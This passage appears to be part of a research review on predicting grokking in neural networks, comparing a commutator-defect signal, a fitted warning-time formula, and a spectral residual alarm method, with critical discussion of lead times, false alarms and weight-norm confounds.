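The commutator defect usually rises before grokking, but its timing says little about when a given network will grok. Xu reports these results for networks that differed only in their random seed:

| Task and learning rate | Defect rises at step | Network groks at step |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets, 0.0001 | 1,000 | 44,000 |
| Brackets, 0.0001 | 9,000 | 32,000 |
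| Brackets, 0.0001 | 13,500 | 29,000 |
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,500 | 16,000 |

Among the bracket networks, the one with the earliest warning grokked last. In two SCAN networks, the defect rose at the same step, but one took four times as long to grok as the other.

Across learning rates, Xu fits the SCAN results with the formula

warning time = 0.149 × (grokking step)^1.18

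The formula describes finished runs and is hard to use for forecasting, because a rise at step 1,500 fits grokking at either about step 4,800 or about step 29,000. For grokking later than about step 39,000, the formula puts the warning before training begins.

The strict 98 per cent threshold for grokking also lengthens some warnings. In one bracket run, the share of the weights' path that lay along its main direction began to fall at step 600, when test accuracy had already reached 95 per cent. Xu counts this as a warning 2,300 steps before grokking. On SCAN, that share kept rising through grokking, so it gave no warning.

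*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, from May 2026, takes a different approach. It looks for changes in how confident the network is about its training examples:

1. Every two steps, record the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer for each of 100 training pairs.
2. Summarise the 100 values by 19 quantiles, which describe how they are spread.
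3. Over each 500-step window, fit a linear rule that predicts the next summaries from earlier ones.
4. Measure how badly the rule reconstructs the real sequence. This error is the residual.

The method raises an alarm when the residual is more than ten times the run's baseline in two consecutive windows. It uses the spectrum of the fitted rule, so it does not measure a gap in the parameter updates.

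On 17 new addition runs, the alarm came before grokking in four of the five networks that grokked, with a median lead of 1,068 steps (95 per cent interval 142 to 2,426). It also went off in six of the 12 networks that did not grok. An alarm was therefore right 40 per cent of the time, compared with a base rate of 29 per cent for grokking across all 17 networks.

On a second set of seeds, the original rule missed all five networks that grokked. A more sensitive rule caught all five but gave false alarms in 11 of the 12 others. The lead times are also generous, because the paper dates grokking to the step where test accuracy passes 99 per cent. Some alarms may have come when accuracy was already rising.

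A "false alarm" here means the network did not grok within the experiment's 6,000 steps. Some networks without weight decay generalise after 500,000 steps, so this tests when a network groks more than whether it ever will.

The weight norm was better than the residual at distinguishing runs that grokked from runs that didn't. In a separate comparison of 22 runs, the largest weight norm correctly ranked a grokking network against a non-grokking one 98 per cent of the time, while the largest residual did so only 41 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. The runs used different strengths of weight decay, which affects both the size of the weights and the time to grok. The norm may therefore only reflect the weight decay setting, so this result does not necessarily mean that shrinking weights cause grokking.

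The networks were more fragile when the residual was high. Random changes of 1 per cent to the weights changed accuracy by an average of 9.0 percentage points in high-residual windows and 2.9 points in low-residual ones. Sorting the same runs by weight norm gave the opposite pattern, with smaller changes in accuracy at high norm than at low norm, so the residual was not just another measure of the norm.

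When the researchers halved the learning rate after an alarm, grokking was not reliably faster, and one network in ten failed to grok. Under both the gap formula and the norm law, halving the learning rate doubles the predicted time to grok, so a speed-up would have been surprising.
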